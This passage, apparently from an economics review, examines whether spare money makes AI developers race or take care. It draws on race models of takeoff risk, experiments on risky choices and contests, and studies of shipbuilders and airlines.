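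Some safety work may depend on people more than on money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power keeps making it cheaper to automate tasks, while human time and expertise limit how cheaply anyone can check the results. AI agents can then do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check. It is still rational for firms to deploy these agents, because the firms keep the gains and others share the risk. Using AI to check AI is a tempting but risky shortcut, because both may have the same blind spots.

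If Catalini and colleagues are right, a developer with new money can speed up much faster than it can expand its checking. They also see a role for firms that can absorb rare, large losses, because those firms can insure and guarantee what their AI agents do. A well-capitalised firm that has promised to pay for failures has a good reason to prevent them, but one that only expects to survive its failures may have less reason to prevent them than it did before it had the money.

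### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the timing of development and leaves out budgets. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1, and development costs them nothing. The safe level of capability rises on its own at a speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay below that level. If either exceeds it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

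A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. (These are different quantities from the α and β of Jensen and colleagues.) The firms can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, a summary of how dangerous a race would be:

- Below (1−*g*)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
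- Between (1−*g*)(α−β) and (1−*g*)α, either can be an equilibrium.
- Above (1−*g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced. But in one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. So each firm may keep racing because it expects the other to.

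In this model, more money could either encourage or discourage pacing. Money for safety research would favour pacing if it raised *g*, the rate of safety progress. Patience can also favour pacing, and a firm with years of cash can probably be more patient. But money may also raise the maximum speed, which would make pacing harder to sustain. If the hazard is constant whenever capability exceeds the safe level, extending the calculation shows that pacing can last only if the hazard is at least (maximum speed − *g*)(α−β). Doubling the maximum speed from 1 to 2 would raise this minimum from 0.5 to 1.5, so pacing could no longer last at a hazard of 0.9.

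Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can't see its rival's progress until the rival deploys a new model, the rival can cheat and build a lead before the firm responds. For intermediate hazards, pacing then lasts only if this delay is short.

*Racing to the precipice* and its successors leave it unclear whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe deters developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so its size doesn't affect their timing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it doesn't cancel out, because a leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing.

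### State hazard, step hazard and the speed of a takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models the race between AI labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

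Gan uses the name "state hazard" for the danger that builds up with time at a given capability, and "step hazard" for the danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The total hazard per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × exp(−*S*),

where *F* is capability, *h* and *k* set the sizes of the state and step hazards, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the state hazard there. If safety research taught nothing, going slower would only add danger.

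The table's results are for three labs unless otherwise noted. Under the common rule, all labs use the research share that maximises their joint payoff.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Racing, four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
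| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, but it keeps all the benefit of arriving early. It accepts a month's delay only if that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership, which benefits the lab that is ahead but not the industry as a whole.

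The common rule nearly halts capability research. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so the labs have almost 2,900 times more compute by then. But investors might not keep paying for chips that developers hardly used for research.

In the model, money affects labs' choices through what each lab stands to lose. If the commercial prize is as large as each lab's existing business, labs put 8% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 49%. These figures rise to 50% and 75% if the prize is three times as large as the business, and to 95% and 81% if it is nine times as large. A developer with a valuable business therefore has a reason to slow down, much as Trout's firms might take care to protect their future profits. But a higher market valuation wouldn't have this effect if it reflected only investors'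 hopes that the developer will win the prize.

When labs race, forcing each one to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%. Labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which offsets some of the benefit. The risk is 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share.

The racing labs in that case have no compute left for customers, and neither do four or five racing labs in the table. This is possible because the model leaves out income from customers. A real lab without customers would need investors or a rich parent company to pay for its chips, and a lab that depended on sales couldn't race this hard for long. These extreme results therefore fit developers with a lot of financial slack.

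The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half of their compute to capability research, then adjusts the value of a head start until the model gives that result. The half share therefore can't be evidence of how hard real labs race. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of a head start makes racing labs devote half of their compute to capability research. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

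### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

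Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety work, but the 25% case suggests the benefit might be limited. If audits made safety research more productive instead, labs would lose 26% to 34% of the improvement by racing faster.

A pledge by one lab to slow down wouldn't achieve much either. If one of three labs cut capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more encouraging result. In their model, a credible commitment to caution also makes rivals more cautious, and it can leave everyone better off.

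The conclusion about the accord follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that labs are free to choose how much compute goes to capability research and that audits affect only safety work. In practice, an auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a board to postpone a launch or stop a training run. Gan doesn't model how well the monitoring works, so the paper can't show how often this would happen.

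### Taking compute from customers

In most race models, developers choose between speed and safety. Gan's paper on allocating compute adds the option of serving customers less. It models a single lab under a regulator who wants to reduce risk but limits how much service customers may lose.

If the lab takes compute for safety work from customers, it still reaches every level of capability on the original date. If it takes the compute from capability research, safety knowledge has more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. At the allocation Gan uses for comparison, moving a unit of compute to safety from research removes 25% more hazard than moving a unit from customers. Taking compute from research can still cost more, depending on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff.

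Delay loses more service if all those chips can serve customers after the takeoff than if none can. If all can, taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of hazard per unit of lost service, while taking it from research removes 0.062. If none can, the figure for research rises to 0.111. The two sources of compute are equally effective when customers would get 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff.

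When the lab does safety research can matter more than where it gets the compute. A constant safety share of 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts this to 5% by the middle of the capability scale, customers lose the same amount of service in total, but the risk falls to 51% without delaying any capability. This works better because early safety research protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less while models are weaker and chips scarcer. Taking compute from capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point.

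More of the cut in compute should come from capability research if the regulator allows a greater loss of service, because each further cut to service hurts customers more. The same is true if capability research already uses more than about 64% of compute, because a small cut to it then causes little delay. Anthropic may be past that point, as at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though these included some safety work and free users.

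This model includes no prices and gives the lab no aims of its own. A real developer that takes compute from paying customers loses income as well as goodwill. A developer with plenty of cash could accept lower sales during the takeoff and start its safety research early, but one that needs those sales to pay its suppliers might have to take the compute from capability research and risk falling behind, or do without the extra safety work.

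## Experiments on wealth, rivalry and risky choices

Race models assume that each developer works out its best response to the others. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, and can change one condition while holding the rest fixed. But researchers have mostly studied money and safety separately. The main experiment on an AI race lets players choose between safe and unsafe moves but doesn't vary their money, while the experiments that vary money give players no way to be careful.

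### A race between paired strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them at random and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 tokens more than Safe, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

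A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 tokens each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

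The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

The 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the level of risk matters. The researchers added that group after running the other two, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The differences between groups were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex.

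The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in 2,888 decisions by 338 people was that players tended to copy their opponents. For a player who had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the log-odds of playing Unsafe next by about 0.6, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. But in the type of model the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, the increase fell to 0.28 and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to the last move may therefore reflect the pair's whole history.

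The result in the paper's title is less robust. Players who treat their rival's position as an aspiration level should take more risks when they fall behind, but the estimated effect of being ahead changes sign between the main regressions and is significant at the 5% level in only one of the four that include it (p = 0.048). In that regression, a one-step lead lowers the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26% if both players have just played Safe. If the leader has just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the same estimates imply that a lead *raises* them by about 19%.

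Race position also depended on earlier choices, since a player could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Comparing leaders with followers therefore partly means comparing reckless players with cautious ones. That difference could hide a real effect of falling behind as easily as create a false one.

The rules gave trailing players another reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 tokens each round at almost no risk. This exemption doesn't carry over to AI, where a developer in second place can do a lot of harm with an unsafe release.

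To explain the results, the researchers built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. Two of its four strategies always make the same move, and the other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. When players strongly favour the strategies that earn the most, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, but participants played Unsafe far more often than that. The model fits the data better when imitation is weaker and players switch strategies at random more often. However, the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data, so the fit isn't an independent test of the model.

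### Gambling with the house's money

Other experiments test how gains and losses affect people's next gamble. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, described a "house-money effect": people take more risk after a gain, as if they were betting the casino's money. After a loss, people usually took less risk unless the gamble offered a chance to win back what they had lost, according to a summary in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*. If boards behave the same way, a developer will take more risk after a success and less after a loss, unless it sees a bet that could recover the loss.

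The evidence since then is mixed. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman gave about 500 Americans similar choices online. After imagining winning $30, 28% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $9, compared with 70% in the original research. After an imagined loss of $30, 17% accepted, compared with 40%. People still gambled more after a gain than after a loss, but most declined the bet even after a gain, so Li and Feldman counted the house-money result as a failed replication. Of the 17 findings they tested, 11 held up and three had mixed support, as Chambers (2025) notes in *Mental accounting under the microscope*.

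Those questions involved no real money. Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2016), in *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse?*, studied 917 casino customers betting real money and found that those who received free play at the entrance placed smaller bets on average. By contrast, *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* found that horse-race bettors made riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses. The results may differ because the casino customers had received a gift, whereas the bettors had won their money.

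Risk-taking also seems to depend on whether people have cashed in their gains. *Closing a mental account* reports that people take more risk while an earlier gain or loss is still on paper, but only in gambles with a small chance of a large win. This version of the effect may be the most relevant to AI start-ups, whose founders often hold unsold shares and make bets of this kind. The form of the money can also change the result. In *Wealth effects and exchange media* (2020), people who played with digital coins showed a house-money effect but no special liking for gambles that let them break even, while people who played with cash showed both. Because these findings depend so much on the setting, they are a poor guide to what a board would do after a funding round.

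### Contests with larger and smaller budgets

*The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing financial slack. Groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. A player's chance of winning was their bid divided by the total of all three bids, and losers didn't get their bids back. Players who cared only about their average earnings would bid 40 tokens whichever budget they were given, much as in some race models a developer with enough money would save any extra.

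| Group | Budget per round | Separate payment | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | None | 46 |
| Medium | 180 | None | 70 |
| High | 540 | None | 46 |
| Wealth | 180 | 360, paid once | 47 |

Bids rose with the first increase in budget and fell with the second. The rise seems to come from relaxing a financial constraint, since 29% of bids in the Medium group were above 90 tokens, more than anyone in the Low group could spend. Baik and colleagues argue that bids then fell because richer players need the prize less. The Wealth group's results support this explanation, because its members had extra money that they couldn't use for bidding and still bid less than the Medium group.

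The size of the fall in bids is harder to explain. In Baik and colleagues' numerical example for risk-averse players, raising the budget from 1,982 to 2,360 tokens lowers the bid only from 21.22 to 21.19, whereas bids in the experiment fell by a third. The players' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their bids either. The pattern may be more general, since an earlier analysis of 39 contest experiments, which Baik and colleagues cite, also found that bids above the theoretical level rose and then fell as budgets grew relative to the prize.

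This experiment does not show that very rich AI developers will slow down. The prize stayed at 180 tokens while the budget grew to three times that amount, but a developer may expect a prize far larger than its funds. Bids in the contest also represent investment in capabilities and endanger nobody.

How people get their money may also matter. Price and Sheremeta (2011), in *Endowment Effects in Contests*, found that players overbid more when they received one large sum for the whole experiment than when they received money each round. In *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests*, players who had to earn their starting money overbid about 11–16% less than those who were given it. A developer funded by a large investment round might therefore spend more aggressively than one that earns the same amount from customers, although investors, unlike experimenters,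 expect something in return.

Players in those experiments competed on equal terms, but Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015), in *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?*, gave competing teams unequal resources. Poor teams tried harder when inequality was moderate, while rich teams tried less hard when it was high. Unequal ability may affect competitors differently from unequal money. *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021) compared several kinds of inequality and found that only unequal ability made disadvantaged players very aggressive.

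Patent-race experiments, in which players invest to reach a discovery first, study how a player's position in the race affects investment. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, contrary to the theory he tested. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort and followers the least.

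The games' different payoffs may explain why these results seem to conflict with the claim that falling behind makes people reckless. Investing in a patent race costs money, whereas an Unsafe move in the AI race paid extra. A trailing AI developer faces both situations, because buying more chips costs money and skipping a test saves it. Falling behind could therefore lead it both to invest less in capabilities and to take more risk in deployment.

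### From players to AI developers

Experimenters can show that money changes behaviour because they decide who gets it, so bold players can't attract more of it, as bold founders may. The AI-race experiment's main findings lack this advantage because the researchers didn't assign race positions or opponents' moves. The experiment also tested race position rather than cash.

The players were also very unlike a company's board, because each decided alone, in a session of about 20 minutes, over a £2 prize. A board has lawyers, investors and time to argue, any of which could make it more cautious or more daring.

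In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A developer that wouldn't have to pay for all the harm it caused has less reason to be careful than the players had. On the other hand, some people who would gamble with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with a stranger's. The experiment can't show which tendency is stronger.

### Testing money directly

A better experiment would keep the race but randomly assign players budgets of, for example, 50, 150 or 500 tokens. It would need at least three budget levels, because the contest results suggest that a moderate increase and a large one can have opposite effects. It would also assign head starts at random, separately from the budgets, so that some rich players began behind and some poor ones ahead.

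In each round, players would first choose how much to spend on capability, which would move them forward. They would then choose whether to release their current product and how much to spend on testing it first. A release would earn income but might take money from a third participant who had no say in the decision. The chance of this harm would rise with the product's capability and fall with testing.

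Rich players would usually have more capable products, making their release decisions hard to compare with those of poor players. The experimenters should therefore, at some point, give everyone the same product and the same information about its dangers. If money affects only how much players invest in capabilities, rich and poor players would test this product equally and be equally willing to release it. Less testing by rich players would suggest that spare money makes them less careful, while more testing would suggest that they spend it on precautions.

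Extra groups could show why money matters. One group would receive money that it couldn't spend in the race but would lose if it had to compensate the third participant. Another would receive the same sum but could neither spend nor lose it. If only the first group became more careful, the likely reason would be that it had more to lose. If both changed in the same way, simply being richer would be the better explanation.

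The experiment would need about 140 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between the two groups' averages. Fernández Domingos and Han had between 49 and 70 pairs per group. A smaller follow-up could replace the players with committees of experienced managers to check whether discussion changes how they use the money.

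## Company studies of slack, research spending and risky launches

Management researchers study executives who, unlike the players in these experiments, spend millions and live with the results for years. They usually use panel studies, which follow the same companies over a long period and compare each company's actions with its finances. The closest parallel to building and then releasing an AI model comes from Japanese shipbuilders, because one researcher looked separately at how much they spent on research and whether they launched their inventions.

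### Research and launches in Japanese shipyards

*A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003) treats innovation as two decisions. A firm first decides how much to spend on research, and it spends more when its performance falls short of its aspiration level or when it has slack, meaning resources to spare. Managers then decide whether to launch what the research has produced. Greve expected them to be more willing to launch when the firm is performing poorly, because managers who are missing their target tolerate more risk. In his model, slack pays for research but has no direct influence on launches.

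Shipbuilders with more slack had a higher research intensity, which usually means research spending as a share of sales. Greve reported no similar effect of slack on innovation launches. Shipbuilders that were performing well had a lower research intensity and launched fewer innovations. Audia and Greve (2006) point out in *Less Likely to Fail* that when results fell further below target, the firms spent more on research but didn't launch more innovations.

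Greve (2003), in *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm*, found that production assets, such as machinery, grew more slowly at firms that were doing well, and that slack had no effect on this growth.

| Decision | More slack | Results further above target | Results further below target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Launching innovations | No effect reported | Fewer launches | No effect |
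| Buying production assets | No effect | Slower growth | Depends on the firm's size |

These results support neither side of the argument about money. Slack apparently didn't make managers more willing to launch, which counts against the idea that it makes firms bold. It led firms to spend more on research, but not on machinery.

If AI developers behaved like shipbuilders, a large funding round would speed up work on new models without making managers more willing to release them. Releases could still become more frequent because there would be more models to release. The evidence of no effect on launches is weaker than the evidence of an effect on research. A firm sets a research budget every year but may go years without an innovation to launch, so a modest effect on launches would be hard to detect.

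The comparison between shipyards and AI companies is least reliable on the source of slack. A shipyard usually builds up spare resources by performing well, and good performance made managers less inclined to make risky launches. A young AI company can raise billions from investors while losing money and trailing its rivals, so it can have a large research budget without the success that kept shipyard managers cautious.

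In the 1980s, General Motors was a rich firm whose managers saw it as unsuccessful. Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, recounts how GM's share of the American car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the world's largest carmaker, but its managers expected it to do as well as it had before. They opened a joint factory with Toyota, bought stakes in Asian carmakers and created a new brand, Saturn. Before the decline became a problem, they had also announced a plan to automate the company's factories, which eventually cost $40 billion. They continued it even when lower sales suggested that GM would end up with too much capacity.

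GM reacted more strongly than most firms do. Greve finds that when results improve, firms often make considerably fewer changes, but when results worsen by the same amount, they make barely more. If developers follow this pattern, one that beat its targets would become noticeably slower to try new things, while one that missed them would hardly speed up.

### When rich and poor firms miss their targets

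Audia and Greve tested whether a firm's resources change how it reacts to poor results. They built on March and Shapira's idea that managers focus on either their aspiration level or the point at which the firm would fail. On this view, managers of a large firm would treat a shortfall as a gap to close, because the firm can survive many bad years. Managers of a small firm would see it as a step towards failure and become more cautious.

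The study used 178 yearly observations of 11 listed shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. The smallest had 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. Expanding a shipyard was risky because demand for ships varied widely, the machinery was too specialised to dispose of easily, and the firms had guaranteed their workers jobs for life.

For each firm, Audia and Greve calculated one target from its own past results and another from the average result of the other shipbuilders that year. For return on equity (profit as a percentage of the shareholders' stake), the data fitted best if managers gave the latest result 90% of the weight in setting their target, and so got used to bad results quickly.

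If a firm's return on equity fell ten percentage points short of this target, the estimates imply that the smallest firm would end the year with about 7% less machinery than if it had met the target, while the largest would have about 31% more. The effect changes from negative to positive at roughly 1,600 employees. A broader measure of expansion, which included other property and staff, gave the same result for small firms. For large firms, it showed a significant increase only when the researchers used return on equity rather than return on assets.

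Falling behind other shipbuilders had no effect. Audia and Greve suggest that managers thought their yards were too different for the comparison to matter, since Greve had earlier found that rivals' results strongly affected radio stations, which are more alike. AI developers are probably closer to radio stations in this respect, because they sell similar products and publish scores on the same tests.

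Stock analysts' profit forecasts give listed companies another target to meet. Missing a forecast can lower a firm's market value and put its top managers' jobs at risk, as Gentry (2012) notes in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*. A listed developer could therefore be under pressure to release a model before the quarter ends, even if its progress meets its own standards.

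The shipbuilding study also has some evidence on money, as distinct from firm size. Audia and Greve controlled for operating cash flow, the cash that each firm's business brought in, and it made no significant difference to expansion in any of their 16 models. Shipyards with more orders waiting expanded more in all 16. Cash flow is only a rough guide to slack, because a firm can have a good year and still owe all the cash to its lenders. Still, the result agrees with Greve's finding that slack didn't affect production assets such as machinery.

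Small firms had good reason to be careful, because when they expanded, their debts rose and interest took up a larger share of their cash from sales. Neither happened at large firms.

If AI companies reacted in the same way, a start-up would cut its chip orders after a disappointing model, and Google would build more data centres. But cutting back helps a shipyard survive a slump, whereas a start-up whose investors expect rapid growth may believe, as Trout argues, that falling behind would put it out of business. Its managers could then be as frightened as those of a small shipyard but spend more instead of less.

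### Conflicting results from other industries

Researchers who studied companies outside AI disagree about whether slack raises or lowers risk. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) lists Jitendra Singh's 1986 study among those that found more risk-taking with more slack, and Philip Bromiley's 1991 study among those that found less. Singh measured risk by executives' ratings of how much risk their firms took, while Bromiley used the spread of stock analysts' forecasts of a firm's earnings. A company with steady income and adventurous research could score high on Singh's measure and low on Bromiley's, so both findings may be right.

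*Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* describes a trap in which struggling firms take bad risks and shrink further. It uses data on 344 low-performing firms in 19 manufacturing industries and defines risk as uncertainty about a firm's income. Risk was lower in firms with high overheads relative to sales, a sign of absorbed slack. It was higher in firms with a lot of debt relative to equity, which had less room to borrow.

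Both results suggest that slack lowers risk, but the second may partly be an arithmetic effect of debt. A firm owes the same interest in good years and bad, so debt makes the income left for shareholders more variable even if managers run the business as before.

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell. They attributed this to spare resources allowing more experiments but also weakening discipline over innovative projects. Later researchers found a similar pattern in the research spending of American listed companies.

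The curve measures innovation, not weaker discipline, which is the part of this explanation that matters for safety. Past the peak, departments with more slack innovate less, and an AI developer that innovated less might be safer. It would be more dangerous if the managers who had stopped questioning weak projects had also stopped insisting on tests. The shape of the curve is also unsettled. Robert Wiseman and Anthony Catanach studied savings and loan associations and argued in 1997 for a U rather than an inverted U.

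Suzuki tries to reconcile such results by separating two kinds of innovation. He expects firms with more slack to do less to refine what they already know, because their problems feel less urgent, and to search more for new knowledge, because new ideas no longer have to produce returns quickly. At an AI developer, refinement would include closing the gaps that users have found in a model's safeguards. A rich developer might then fund ambitious research into new safety methods but be slow to repair its existing filters. Suzuki derived his argument from theory and didn't test it.

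The kind of slack matters too. Geiger and Makri studied 208 technology-intensive manufacturers between 1989 and 1995. They predicted that the effect of slack on the number and quality of innovations would depend on how much research a firm already did. The prediction held for available slack, such as spare cash, but not for slack tied up in overheads. AI developers do a great deal of research and get available slack from funding rounds, so these manufacturers may be a better guide to their behavior than shipyards are.

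### What counts as risk

Researchers still count research spending as risk-taking. *A meta-analysis of risk taking and corporate performance* (2022) combines 406 results from 56 studies and measures risk-taking by debt, research spending and firm size. But Audia and Greve used size to measure how well a firm's resources protected it, and *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* uses debt to measure a firm's lack of slack. When the same figures can stand for either slack or risk, a correlation between the two may reflect only how the researchers defined them.

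If a developer raises $10 billion by selling shares and spends $4 billion of it on research, it becomes less risky when risk is measured by debt relative to equity, but more risky when it is measured by research spending. Neither measure shows whether the developer now tests its models more or less carefully before releasing them.

The table lists what each measure would pick up at an AI developer.

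| Source | Measure of risk | What it would capture at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Executives' ratings | How bold managers think the company is |
| Bromiley | Spread of earnings forecasts | How hard its profits are to predict |
| *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* | Uncertainty of income | How unsteady its income is |
| *Organizational Slack and Risk‐taking Behaviour* | Pricing of new products | Commercial gambles on the price of a new model |
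| Greve, on research | Research intensity and launches | Capability investment and the number of releases |
| Audia and Greve | Growth of machinery and factories | Growth in computing power |
| *A meta-analysis of risk taking and corporate performance* | Debt, research costs and size | How much it borrows, researches and grows |

If a study measures risk by research spending, a finding that slack increases risk-taking means only that slack pays for research. Greve's research study avoids this problem by treating launches separately. Audia and Greve describe launching an innovation as riskier than raising the research budget.

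Research intensity is also a misleading measure of risk-taking at a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about 112 times its 2023 revenue. If a company grew that much and spent 50 times as much on research, its research intensity would fall by more than half, making it appear far more cautious. Higher sales may also partly explain the lower research intensity of successful shipbuilders.

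*Measures of firm risk-taking* assesses risk by how much ratios such as research spending to sales vary, using data on American listed companies from 1992 to 2016. Earlier work had looked only at how large the ratios were. A developer that spent half its revenue on research every year would look risky by the old method and safe by the new one. Both methods measure business risk, and a dangerous release would affect neither measure unless it also changed the company's accounts.

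*All risk-taking is not the same* (Arrfelt, Mannor and colleagues, 2018) combined 257 studies to compare four of the choices that researchers most often count as risk-taking. The four had different and sometimes competing effects on firms' risk and performance, and the authors doubt that they should be grouped together. An average effect of slack on "risk-taking" would therefore mean little, and the large meta-analyses don't provide one. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, for example, is about how slack improves performance through firms' moves against competitors.

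### Cause, effect and missing firms

Money may be correlated with certain behaviour without causing it. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004), a meta-analysis of 80 samples, finds that spare cash, slack in overheads and unused borrowing capacity are all correlated with better financial results. Slack may help firms do well, but firms that do well also have money left over. A simple comparison of rich and poor firms therefore mixes the effect of money with the effect of success. In the shipyards, success reduced launches, so such a comparison could have missed any increase caused by slack.

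The better studies measure performance separately from slack. *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* also controls for each firm's earlier risk and profitability. In their analysis of machinery, Audia and Greve compared each shipbuilder with itself over time, so permanent differences between firms couldn't explain the result.

These methods don't help if managers raise money because they already intend to take a risk, since the money then comes before the risk without causing it. *Organizational Slack and Risk‐taking Behaviour* linked growing slack to riskier pricing, but a firm planning an aggressive launch might have saved up for it. Similarly, AI developers often raise money for chips and training they have already planned.

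Missing data from companies that failed or never published accounts can also distort the results. Of the 11 shipbuilders, one failed and another left the stock market, and Audia and Greve kept the years for which they had complete data. They also identified 12 unlisted builders of medium and large ships, two of which failed, but couldn't get their accounts. If struggling small yards that took risks were more likely to be missing from the data, small yards in general were less cautious than the study suggests.

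Earlier research may have been so inconsistent partly because researchers studied different kinds of firms. Audia and Greve found only six studies that showed how firms' risk-taking responded to results below target. Four reported that firms took more risk as results got worse, and two reported that they took less. Some of the researchers looked only at weak firms, which they defined variously as the worst-performing fifth, the tenth with the worst bankruptcy scores, or firms whose sales had fallen in at least four years out of seven.

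With only 11 firms, it is also hard to tell why size mattered. The larger shipbuilders were much more diversified (the correlation between size and diversification was 0.77). Audia and Greve controlled for any general effect of diversification on expansion, but not for diversified firms reacting differently to bad results. Mitsubishi may have kept investing because it had other businesses to fall back on. If so, its behaviour is a better guide to Google, which has advertising income, than to an equally large company that sells only AI.

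Even with these corrections, the studies measure commercial risk rather than danger to other people, and the two can move in opposite directions. A small shipyard that stops buying machinery after a bad year counts as cautious in Audia and Greve's data, but if it keeps worn-out cranes in use for longer, the people working under them are less safe.

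## Airline finances and accident records

Airline records let researchers compare a company's finances with harm to people, not only with its commercial gambles. In the United States, even privately held airlines must disclose their financial results, and the National Transportation Safety Board keeps careful records of accidents, according to Brigham Young University's account of research by its professor Peter Madsen. Airlines also report how many flights they make, so researchers can calculate accidents per flight. Data are poorer elsewhere. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) reports that many of the world's airlines with fatal accidents had no available operating data, so researchers could not calculate reliable accident rates for them. Most of the research therefore covers American carriers, and even with this better data, researchers disagree about whether richer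 airlines are safer.

### Accidents per departure

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Earlier researchers had found little connection between finances and accidents, but they had studied few carriers over short periods, and accidents are rare. Each airline in Rose's data averaged about 1.3 accidents a year and one fatal accident every six years.

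Rose used a Poisson model, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. It assumes that each flight has a small chance of an accident, so an airline's expected number of accidents in a year is

departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's operating margin + other factors).

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating expenses. If *b* is negative, more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profit through repairs, claims and lost bookings. The other factors include average flight length, experience and the share of international flights. A separate term for each year accounts for changes that affected every airline, such as better aircraft.

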